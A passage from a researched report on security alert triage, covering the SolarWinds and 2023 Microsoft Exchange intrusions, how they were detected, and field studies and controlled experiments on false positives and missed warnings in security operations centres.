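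TechRadar suggested that staff cuts at DHS and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might have weakened the department's defences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. Geller (2026), in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, reported in August that five members of the Homeland Security Committee had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the cuts. The lawmakers said Congress did not know enough about the administration's changes to CISA.

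The link between the staff cuts and the HSIN breach is still a guess. There is no public evidence that CISA's staff judged these alerts, and DHS has not published staffing figures for the team that protected the network. Analysts judged the alerts twice, so the alerts did not go unread for lack of people. Cuts could still have contributed less directly, for example if the remaining analysts were hurried or if an experienced colleague who would have questioned the first ruling had left. Records of the team's workload and experience before and after the cuts would help test this.

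The GAO is also reviewing the breach itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*, reported on 8 October that the office was expected to criticise DHS for telling Congress late about this and other incidents, according to one person familiar with the review. The GAO had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. A report limited to the late notice would not explain the analysts' reasoning for the two dismissals in May.

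## Alerts that were followed up: FireEye in 2020 and the State Department in 2023

Like the Homeland Security alerts that analysts dismissed in May 2026, the alerts at FireEye in November 2020 and at the US State Department in June 2023 could have had a harmless cause. Security staff at FireEye and the State Department investigated anyway, and both teams found foreign spies who had also broken into many other organisations.

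### The second phone at FireEye

FireEye, which made the malware detector that Target had installed, was a victim of a large espionage campaign in 2020. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks, and had hidden a backdoor in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed the tampered updates as its own, and nearly 18,000 customers received them. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* dates the updates to between March and May 2020 and reports that the backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators in messages disguised as Orion's normal traffic. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that administrators commonly give Orion wide powers over a network,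 which the spies could use to move further into it. They did so at only a small share of the customers, including nine US government agencies and about 100 companies, according to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*.

*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), the FireEye chief executive's testimony to two House committees, is the main account of the discovery. FireEye's employees needed a password and a code from their phone to get into the network. In late November 2020, the security team received an alert that one employee's account had registered a second phone for these codes. Mandia called the alert "peculiar" but said that such registrations are common when popular new phones come out. The team followed it up and found that the employee had not registered a new device, which meant that somebody else had the employee's password and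 was now receiving the codes too.

FireEye then put more than 100 people on the investigation, and they worked almost around the clock for weeks. They soon found that the intruders had searched for specific keywords and targeted specific people, which suggested that someone had given them a list of things to find out. On 8 December FireEye announced that a state had probably attacked it and had taken the programs it used to test its customers' defences.

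At that point FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting nearly every other lead, its investigators examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers and decompiled Orion, turning the finished program back into code that people can read. Charles Carmakal, an executive at FireEye's incident response arm, said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) that they went through 50,000 lines of code. They found the backdoor, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect it the next day.

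The security software first raised an alert that correctly reported the registration of a phone, although popular retellings tend to credit an observant person with noticing what the software had missed. The alert could not establish who had registered the phone, and a person then asked whether the registration was what it seemed.

Press accounts differ on the details. In Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain*, staff brief Mandia about the odd notification before anyone speaks to the employee, but his testimony mentions no briefing at that stage. *FireEye Breach Discovery*, r-dube's blog digest of reports by Politico and Yahoo News, states that the automated alert went to both the employee and the security team, and that the employee then told the team the device belonged to someone else. The digest also states that the intruders "attempted" to enrol a phone, whereas Mandia said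 a phone had been registered.

It matters whether the alert went to the employee or to an analyst. If the system notified the employee automatically, the crucial question was built into the software, and other companies could easily copy it. If an analyst had to decide to ask the employee, the outcome depended more on that analyst's judgment. Mandia's wording, "we followed up on the alert", fits either version.

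FireEye's success was also limited, because its follow-up exposed the campaign but did not save its own tools. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee the intruders had been in the network for "several months". Mandia also had a commercial reason to tell the story well. CRN's *Kevin Mandia* reports that he told investors exposing the hackers had helped the whole business. The basic sequence of alert, answer and investigation is the same in all the accounts, though, and only the investigation makes FireEye look especially good.

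### What one question was worth

Asking the employee was a good move because it is quick enough to do for every new phone registration. Suppose a company sees 1,000 registrations a year and an intruder is behind one of them. Investigating each one the way FireEye eventually did would be impractical. Asking each employee "Was this you?" would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, or about two working weeks for one person.

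Suppose also that an employee whose account an intruder has used says no 99% of the time, and that an employee who really did register a phone mistakenly says no once in 1,000 times. Before the question, the probability of an attack is 0.1%. After a "no", it is:

P(attack | "no") = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

If employees are more forgetful and wrongly say no once in 100 times, the figure is about 9%. That would still justify a proper investigation, because the company would get about 11 denials a year and a SOC can look into that many thoroughly.

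The question works because an intruder's registration and a genuine one lead to opposite answers, which is true regardless of the invented figures. 3CX's check on VirusTotal took just as little effort, but new malware and a harmless program would both probably have passed it. Analysts choosing a check need to consider whether its result would differ if an attacker were behind the event. Many routine checks fail this test, including a scan for known malware on a machine where the intruder is using a stolen password.

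The question also has to reach the actual employee, because an intruder who controls the employee's mailbox can answer an email in their place. CISA warned that intruders were targeting the email accounts of key staff, including incident responders, and advised victims to discuss the case through separate channels. Calling a number already on file or asking in person would avoid the problem. Mandia did not say which method FireEye used.

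### What others had seen of the same campaign

At least three other organisations had come across the campaign before FireEye exposed it. Each had traced suspicious activity to its Orion software or the server running it, which was better evidence than a phone registration.

| Organisation | Date in 2020 | What it saw | What it told SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | May to June | Orion contacting websites for an unknown purpose | Reported it in June and asked for an investigation |
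| Volexity, working for a think tank | June to July | An intruder stealing email, probably by way of the SolarWinds server | Nothing |
| A security company, not publicly named by the regulator | October | Orion downloading a malicious file | Reported it and repeatedly asked for help |
| Palo Alto Networks | Before 13 December | An attempt to download Cobalt Strike onto a SolarWinds server | Possibly the October report in the row above |
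| FireEye | November to December | A second phone, then the backdoor in Orion's code | Reported the backdoor on 12 December |

According to *Volexity News*, another digest by the blogger r-dube (2021), the security company Volexity had dealt with the same group at one American think tank three times, in late 2019, in early 2020, and in June and July 2020. After the first intrusion, Volexity found tools that had kept the group hidden for several years, as it recounted in Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers' capabilities include bypassing MFA*. Volexity removed the group, but it returned through a flaw in the think tank's email server, and the third time through Orion.

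Volexity concluded that the SolarWinds server was the likely source of the third infection but could not determine exactly how the breach had happened, so it was "not in a position to report the circumstances" to SolarWinds, according to its statement in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020). Ernest Tan applied a similar standard at SingHealth, where staff had to confirm a breach before they could report it. Volexity's caution is easier to defend, because a security company that wrongly accuses a software maker can do real damage. But SolarWinds had the source code and could have investigated further than Volexity could. Telling SolarWinds that its server was suspected, but that the breach was still unexplained, would have carried little risk, and SolarWinds already had a similar report from the Justice Department.

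Palo Alto Networks responded well to its own alert. Its software blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, the remote-control tool that also appeared in the Irish and Capita attacks, and its SOC isolated the server and investigated. The company later wrote that it had thought this was "an isolated incident" until the SolarWinds news broke on 13 December. It also sent the technical signs of the attack to its customers' security products. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the company had spent 2,500 hours checking its systems, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Should Have Been More ‘Vigilant’*.

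Skilled analysts with time to investigate treated the server as the victim of an attack and did not discover that the software on it was the attacker's way in. Their response was enough to protect Palo Alto Networks, but it did not help the thousands of other customers running the same updates. A company that has just stopped an attack has little reason to keep investigating on their behalf.

### Two reports that met at SolarWinds

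SolarWinds was in the best position to connect these events because customers reported at least two of them to the company. The evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, against SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) sets out one side's allegations, but it quotes internal messages that staff wrote at the time. It refers to the first customer only as "U.S. Government Agency A", though a passage of Brown's testimony identifies the agency as the Department of Justice (DOJ).

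The Justice Department installed Orion on a trial basis in May 2020. In June it told SolarWinds that the software was contacting websites for no known reason. SolarWinds traced the activity to a part of Orion called the BusinessLayer, which was trying to send out information about the department's network. This was the right place to look, because FireEye found the backdoor in a BusinessLayer file six months later.

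A SolarWinds employee wrote in an internal chat on 18 June that his biggest fear was that "there are other cases like this but unnoticed". In July Brown considered whether the attacker had already been in the department's network or whether someone was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. He called the incident "very concerning". The investigation did not find the cause, but it found numerous weaknesses in Orion, some of them years old. Staff complained that they had too few people to fix them.

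The investigators seem to have been looking for mistakes in their own code that an attacker could exploit. They found plenty, which may have made the search feel productive. It would have been more useful to ask whether all the code in the finished product was theirs. Brown later recalled that FireEye's investigators had decompiled the software and seen that part of it "didn't look like our code", according to ISACA's *Post Breach Lessons Learned From SolarWinds CISO Tim Brown*. SolarWinds' own developers could presumably have recognised that at least as easily if anyone had asked them to compare the published file with what they had written.

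In October the unnamed security company reported that Orion's BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The details resemble the attack on Palo Alto Networks, but the SEC did not identify the company. Several SolarWinds employees immediately noticed the similarity to the Justice Department's case. On 5 November the customer asked on a call whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave like this, another simple question that could have settled a great deal. According to the SEC, an employee answered no and messaged a colleague during the call, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds blamed a patch that the customer had not installed. The customer wrote back that this looked like an unknown vulnerability and urged SolarWinds to treat it as an attack from outside.

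The second report should have greatly changed SolarWinds' estimate. Suppose that after the first one the company put the chance that someone had tampered with Orion at 5%, and thought a local break-in at the Justice Department far more likely. If Orion had been tampered with, there might be a 50% chance that another customer would report the same module misbehaving within a few months. If it had not, such a coincidence might have a 2% chance. Then:

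P(tampering | second report) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.57

Neither customer could make this calculation because neither knew about the other, and the employee's answer on the call kept them from finding out. SolarWinds could have made it but scored each incident separately. Its response plan rated incidents from 0 to 3. Security compromises affecting several customers were supposed to score at least 2, which would have brought in the chief executive. Staff scored both incidents 0. The SEC says they treated the second as a problem for one customer even though they had linked it to the first.

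In July 2024 a federal judge took a more lenient view and dismissed most of the SEC's case, though he let claims about a security statement on SolarWinds' website go ahead. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) report in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that the judge held that neither incident was objectively significant at the time and that the SEC's argument about them worked only with hindsight. Their law firm had filed a brief for business groups supporting SolarWinds' position, but they quote the judge directly on this.

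The judge thought two misclassified incidents were too few to show that SolarWinds' system for disclosing problems to investors was defective. That did not settle whether its engineers had enough evidence to look harder. Staff messages show that they saw the connection before anyone knew the outcome. Still, the two reports stand out more in hindsight than they would have then. In the first half of 2020, SolarWinds was also dealing with attacks on at least nine customers of a separate product line, and in September an engineering manager wrote that there were more new security issues than his teams could resolve.

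SolarWinds reacted very differently on 12 December, when FireEye's chief executive phoned SolarWinds' chief executive and FireEye could show the malicious code. The earlier customers had described symptoms, which could have had other explanations, and SolarWinds had to find the cause. 3CX similarly changed its mind when CrowdStrike gave it full details.

Mandia argued in his testimony that companies keep quiet about intrusions because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price. He proposed a confidential channel among a small group of agencies and security companies, partly modelled on the system that lets American pilots report safety problems without punishment. FireEye would presumably have been in that group, so the proposal suited its business. But the channel would have given Volexity somewhere to send an unproven suspicion, and might have brought together the evidence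 from the think tank and the Justice Department by July 2020.

### "Big Yellow Taxi" at the State Department

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. With the key, the group could forge tokens for almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It used forged tokens against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

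The details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including the State Department and Microsoft. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that the company failed to detect the theft of its own key and only learned that something was wrong from a customer.

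That customer was the State Department. Its SOC had written its own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", after three years of dealing with unusual access to its mailboxes. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or application opens items in a mailbox. The SOC used this log to list all the applications that normally accessed the department's email and work out how they usually behaved, so that it could raise an alert when one departed from that pattern. The alerts identified the application and gave some context about the mailbox, which gave an analyst more information than Target's "malware.binary" alert.

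This approach suited an attack that nobody had foreseen. Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens as valid, so there was no failed login, and there was no malware on a State Department machine. But the intruders had to open emails to read them, and CISA concluded after imitating the attack that the intruders could not have done this without leaving entries in this log.

The Board dates the first detection to 15 June in one place and 16 June in another. The SOC probably noticed anomalies on Thursday the 15th and several Big Yellow Taxi alerts on Friday the 16th. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false positives before. The SOC classed the alert as moderate. Analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that Friday, before a holiday weekend.

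FireEye could settle the matter by asking one employee a yes-or-no question. The State Department's analysts had no such person to ask, so they looked at whose mailboxes the alerts concerned and quickly saw that the owners were helping to prepare Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. A technical fault was unlikely to affect just those people. A new application given only to the travel team could have produced the same pattern, so the pattern was not proof of an intrusion, but the SOC could check whether such an application existed. The pattern also suggested who might want the emails and which other accounts to examine. By 19 June the department had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six accounts. It later found seven more.

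The State Department could recognise the attack but not stop it alone, because the stolen key was Microsoft's. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not discover until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. It disabled the key in the last week of June, though the Board's dates for this differ slightly. If the State Department had dismissed the alert as another false positive, Microsoft would have started looking later, and the group would have kept its access to the other victims for longer.

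### Logs, skill, staff and luck

The State Department was able to detect the intrusion because it had the MailItemsAccessed log, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought one. The Commerce Department had not, and it learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the intruders first accessed its data on 6 June. According to the dates the State Department gave the FBI, the intruders began opening its mailboxes on 13 June, so its SOC noticed them within about three days.

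The two departments faced the same intruders in the same month, but Commerce lacked the log it needed to get an alert, which is enough to explain why it saw nothing. The missing log also hampered Commerce afterwards. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging but could not supply earlier records, because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard, at no extra charge.

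Having the log was not enough either. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, because it is very large, and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department needed people who knew what normal access looked like and had time to write rules about it. Much of its success therefore came from skill, mostly applied in writing the rule well before June 2023.

FireEye needed rare skill only at the end, when it decompiled Orion and found the backdoor, which few organisations could have done. Almost anyone could have asked about the phone, and a short script could send the question automatically, although it is harder to say whether the investigation that followed could be done without someone pursuing a goal. Palo Alto Networks also had skilled people, and SolarWinds had the source code and the developers who wrote it, but neither found the backdoor. Unlike them, FireEye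 had an intrusion it couldn't explain any other way, and it kept investigating until it found the cause.

Staffing mattered in a similar way. FireEye's more than 100 investigators were far more than most victims can afford, and SolarWinds' engineers were overwhelmed by comparison. But FireEye committed those people only after the employee had denied registering the phone, which a single analyst, like the one on duty at Capita, could have found out. A small team could not have traced the intrusion back to SolarWinds, so without a large staff FireEye might have removed the intruders from its own network and left the wider campaign running.

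A simple question helps only if the person who answers it knows the answer and gives it honestly. FireEye's employee knew whether he had registered a phone. Hospital C in Ireland asked its security supplier about its Cobalt Strike alerts, and the supplier wrongly replied that the risk was low. The security company that asked SolarWinds about Orion in November 2020 went to the right people, but by the SEC's account they misled it.

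Luck probably played a larger part at FireEye than at the State Department. The intruders chose to register a phone, which set off an alert. Volexity had seen the same group get past the phone check at the think tank without a new phone, using a secret key they stole from the webmail server that linked it to the check. If they had managed that at FireEye, there would have been no second phone to ask about. The employee might also have just bought a new phone and assumed the message was about that one. The State Department's rule depended less on luck, because any intruder who read email through Microsoft's service would have left traces in the log.

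Both cases are also famous because the alerts turned out to be real. Neither Mandia nor the Board said how many earlier alerts of the same kind staff had checked and found harmless, or how many they had let pass. FireEye's staff may have asked about every new phone for years, or they may have asked about this one because something else about it looked odd. Other organisations can adopt a routine check and estimate the work involved, but one analyst's hunch is much harder to copy.

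## How common missed warnings are: field studies, surveys and incident counts

Case reports help explain how a warning can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often warnings fail because most begin with an attack that succeeded and became known. An intrusion that an analyst stops in the first hour rarely leads to an inquiry, a fine or a news story, so few such cases are reported, which creates selection bias.

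The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 attacks set off an alert in a year, and defenders stop 90 of them. Another 10 attacks set off no alert, and all succeed. An investigator who studies the 20 resulting breaches will find a missed warning in half of them, even though the defenders followed up on 90% of their warnings.

The investigator also knows which alert mattered, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Moving on from the "malware.binary" alert would be much easier to defend if Target's analysts had already seen that label on 500 harmless files that year than if they had seen it only twice. Judging their decision fairly therefore requires knowing how many identical alerts the staff had correctly dismissed, and the public accounts of Target do not include that number.

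In November 2021 an intruder broke into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, searched the centre's records for the intruder's internet address. About a month before the break-in, it had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines, including the later victim, on five different days. Each scan raised an alert. Over 578 days the centre's automatic blocking system dealt with 3,368,776 alerts about attackers scanning many addresses, so these five were roughly one in 670,000. A case report that omitted that total could easily present them as five missed warnings.

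### What analysts call a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is the best-known field study of analysts. The three Oxford researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, made in conversation. Among survey respondents who gave figures, one said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Of the 20 respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

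The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may correctly find an outdated version of Java that the company already knows about and has chosen to keep. Interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

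A vendor can reduce false alarms by writing better rules. Benign triggers are harder to remove, because recognising them takes knowledge of the organisation. In one SOC, analysts spent time on a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Some alerts are hard to classify as either. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

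This difference in vocabulary may explain an apparent contradiction. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 SOC staff, who did not consider false positives a major problem. Staff who don't count benign triggers as false positives could honestly say this and still spend most of their day on harmless alerts.

Some of the interviews also suggest that some analysts elsewhere do not share the reluctance to report seen at SingHealth. An engineer at a monitoring company told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts there were "afraid not to raise" alarms to the customer. A provider may lose a contract or pay a fine for missing an attack, while the customer does much of the work of checking false alarms. Providers therefore escalate more, but this leaves the decision to the customer, who may know less about attacks.

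The researchers approached senior managers, who forwarded the survey and helped arrange interviews with their staff, so the sample was not random. Most of the SOCs were in the United Kingdom and worked in the security sector. A SOC that had recently missed an attack may well have declined to take part.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. As these practitioners handed more work to large language models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks that people might miss by relying too much on the models. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. The researchers recruited only people with experience of such models, mainly through their own contacts and LinkedIn. The interviews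 recorded what practitioners feared and had noticed, so they don't establish how many attacks anyone missed.

Most research on the subject relies on interviews and questionnaires. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, reviewed 55 papers with user studies on security alarms and related work. They counted 34 interview studies and nine questionnaires, but only seven field exercises.

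### Matching alerts to attacks

Yang and colleagues were able to go further because NCSA gave them both its alerts and its forensic reports. The alerts numbered 115.6 million between April 2018 and July 2022, all from one network monitoring tool, Zeek. The forensic reports covered 227 successful attacks since 2002, of which 11 fell in the years with alert data. With help from two of the centre's analysts, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause:

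| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack, automatically blocked | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The share of "false" alerts here depends heavily on what counts as real. About 99.99% were false if only successful attacks count, but the share falls to between 49% and 73% if failed attacks count too, depending on what caused the unexplained alerts. More than 2.5 million of the benign triggers were messages about logging failures, which nobody would mistake for an attack.

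The 0.01% figure depends mostly on one attack. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, but the database break-in set off 1,101 of them because the intruder used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Without that break-in, only 13 alerts, or about one in a million, would have come from successful attacks.

The SOC found seven of the 11 attacks through Zeek's alerts. Users, other people or other tools found the remaining four, for which Zeek had raised no relevant alert. In three of those four, the intruder only stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails, which left little for a network monitor to detect. So none of the 11 attacks resembles the Target breach, where a relevant alert reached the SOC but an outsider had to reveal the intrusion.

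Someone still had to act on the alerts. In the database break-in, Zeek sent its first alert at 03:44, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour window. Among the attacks with precise times in the 20-year record, more began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. The SOC runs around the clock, with fewer people at night.

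Seven attacks are too few to establish how reliable the SOC was. Even if it missed 35% of the attacks that set off alerts, it would have a 5% chance of catching seven in a row. The forensic reports also cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so alerts from an unnoticed intrusion could be among the 3.4 million unexplained ones. NCSA is also unusual because parts of its network are deliberately open to outside researchers, and its SOC had nine members, whereas Capita often had one analyst on duty.

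*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days at two customers of a commercial SOC, a large educational institution and an IT company. That is roughly 700,000 alerts for each incident. The SOC's analysts saw fewer alerts than this, because the researchers included alerts from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy. The SOC counted an incident only if at least one step of the attack had succeeded.

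The SOC believed, based on its dealings with customers, that it had missed no incidents. Those dealings are some evidence that it missed none of the attacks customers discovered themselves, but customers could not have complained about intrusions they didn't know about.

### How analysts close tickets

Direct observation shows how analysts make these dismissals. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two doctoral students spent 14 months as analysts in a large university's SOC. The team also built an AI assistant that gathered evidence on an alert and drafted a report. Six of the SOC's analysts used it on 108 tickets in the spring and summer of 2026.

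The assistant labeled 40 of the alerts uncertain. The analysts closed 26 of these as benign and left 12 uncertain. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a computer inside a network reachable from outside. An intruder could use such a tunnel to keep access. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up tunnels for their own projects, but the assistant did not have this information.

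Those 15 alerts are close to the missing figure, because they are nearly identical and analysts dismissed every one. The dismissals were probably right, but nobody checked them independently. If one tunnel had belonged to an intruder, the analysts would have closed that ticket for the same reasons. On 26 of the 108 tickets, the analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Someone reading such a ticket after a breach would see a confident judgment and might not learn of any doubt.

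The tickets cannot be used to estimate how often the whole SOC misjudged or dismissed alerts, because analysts chose which alerts to take to the assistant and managers gave access only to experienced staff. A researcher could test the analysts' decisions by returning to the closed tickets months later and looking for signs of an intruder.

### Dwell time and who found the intruder

Security companies publish much larger counts of incidents. One of the most widely cited comes from Mandiant, which sells investigations, simulated attacks and advice. Mandiant was FireEye's incident response arm in 2020 and now belongs to Google. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks its consultants investigated during 2025, so it leaves out victims who never discovered the intrusion, handled it themselves or hired another company.

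Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. In Mandiant's cases, the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Mandiant attributed the increase largely to cases of espionage and of North Koreans getting hired as remote IT workers, which had a median of 122 days. The rise may reflect a different mix of attacks, so it is weak evidence that SOCs got worse at handling alerts.

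Mandiant also recorded how victims first learned of the attack:

| First evidence came from | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organisation | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The categories record who found the intruder, not whether an earlier alert existed or what staff did with it. The second and third rows therefore don't measure the share of victims whose alerts failed. Target would presumably appear in the second row, because the Justice Department told it about the breach 12 days after the first FireEye alerts, but so would a company that had no alert at all. Capita would probably appear in the first row, even though it left its alert unattended for 58 hours.

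Dwell time has a similar problem. Capita's first alert came eight minutes after the intruder got in, but the company did not declare a major incident until seven days later. Either event could reasonably count as discovery. The time from the first relevant alert to containment would be a more useful measure for missed warnings, but the published summary does not include it.

Mandiant also found that the median time between criminals breaking into a network and passing it to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a more serious attacker may be coming. The advice would have helped the Irish health service. But the figure covers only intrusions in which a second group arrived, and a SOC deciding whether to follow the advice also needs to know how often routine infections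 lead to one. If very few do, giving them all high priority would make the priority label much less useful.

The security company Kaspersky comes closer to counting missed warnings. It sells compromise assessments, in which its analysts search a customer's network for intruders that the customer's defences may have overlooked. Davison (2026) reports in *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses* that malicious activity had gone on for more than three months in 31% of the incidents they analysed. Among high-severity compromises, the share was 52%, and the oldest had lasted four years.

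Kaspersky also reported that organisations missed 60% of the incidents because their tools had produced no high-confidence alert. Some of these incidents may have triggered no alert at all, and others only a weak one that nobody investigated. Reviewing every weak alert would help only in the second case. The summary does not give separate figures for the two cases, or for how many of the remaining 40% had a clear alert that staff ignored, so neither percentage shows how many victims ignored a warning.

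Communication problems appeared in 32% of the assessments, including unclear confirmation of who had done what and knowledge lost when staff left. This is consistent with the failures at SingHealth and the Irish health service, but Davison's summary does not link the problems to particular missed alerts.

The sample probably exaggerates how common long intrusions are. Some customers presumably buy an assessment because they already suspect an intrusion, and the service is designed to find what others have missed. Davison doesn't say how many customers or incidents the sample includes. Kaspersky also sells the kind of regular outside assessment it recommends, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

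### Surveys of overload

Surveys often provide the most dramatic numbers about ignored alerts. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* describes a survey of hundreds of security professionals by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. Respondents said that the volume of false positives was causing burnout and making teams miss real threats. Their answers are good evidence about their own workload but much weaker evidence about missed threats, because respondents can know only about the ones that somebody later found.

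The 2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report found that 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open daily, according to Security Magazine. An open alert may be unread, under investigation or waiting for a repair. Many cloud security tools send alerts about risky settings, such as a database that anyone on the internet can reach. Leaving such an alert open is a risk, but there may be no attacker involved. The report also found that 62% thought alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover and 60% thought it had created friction, which are harms to the workforce rather than missed attacks.

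When presenting the NCSA study, Yang (2024) quoted another survey in which 70% of respondents mentioned an emotional effect from managing threat alerts. That is a good reason to improve the job, but the figure would measure missed attacks only if someone had also compared the detection records of distressed and untroubled analysts.

Even a reliable count of unread alerts would reveal little about missed attacks. After automatic blocking, NCSA's SOC still had about 13,764 alerts a day. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating investigations, found in a user study that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. If all nine members of NCSA's SOC spent eight hours a day investigating alerts individually, at ten minutes each, they would get through 432, or about 3%. Yet the SOC caught all seven known attacks that had set off relevant alerts, presumably because its staff could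 dismiss large groups of alerts together and notice a machine behaving very differently from the rest.

### What a reliable count would require

None of these studies shows what share of breaches had an earlier warning, or what share of dismissed alerts belonged to real attacks. The logs from NCSA and the commercial SOC are strong evidence that successful attacks account for a tiny share of network alerts. The four NCSA attacks without a relevant alert, and Kaspersky's 60% figure, suggest that missing or weak alerts are a substantial part of the problem. The evidence neither supports nor refutes the common claim that most breaches follow an ignored warning.

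A SOC could estimate its own error rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts, but this would take a lot of work. In the illustrative company from the 3CX discussion, about one dismissal in 2,000 was wrong, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about five mistakes. At 15 minutes per alert, checking the sample would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Fifteen minutes might also be too short to find what the first analyst missed.

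The evidence may also have disappeared by then. NCSA keeps its connection records for two years, but Mandiant says 90 days is standard elsewhere, and it found that intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days. A SOC could reduce the work of this check by sampling more heavily from machines with several unrelated alerts, where a mistake is more likely. It could also plant harmless imitations of attacks among the real alerts and count how many its analysts caught. It would know the right answers in advance, but the result would apply only to attacks like the imitations.

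## Controlled tests of people and AI systems at judging alerts

In a controlled test, researchers build or label the whole queue of alerts, so they know the right answer for each one and can count wrong dismissals. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the share of false alarms, and compare the results.

### Half false alarms, or six out of seven

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect people who judge alerts. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019, through computing mailing lists, two security courses and the university's IT security office. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and had to escalate or dismiss 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between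 the logins.

One sample alarm listed 4 successful logins from Seattle and 11 from Moscow, an hour and 45 minutes apart. It gave a 0% chance that the user had a VPN, which can make someone appear to be in another country. The volunteers also had a written playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. Nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

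The researchers discarded one volunteer's answers for failing an attention check, which left 25 people in one group and 26 in the other.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
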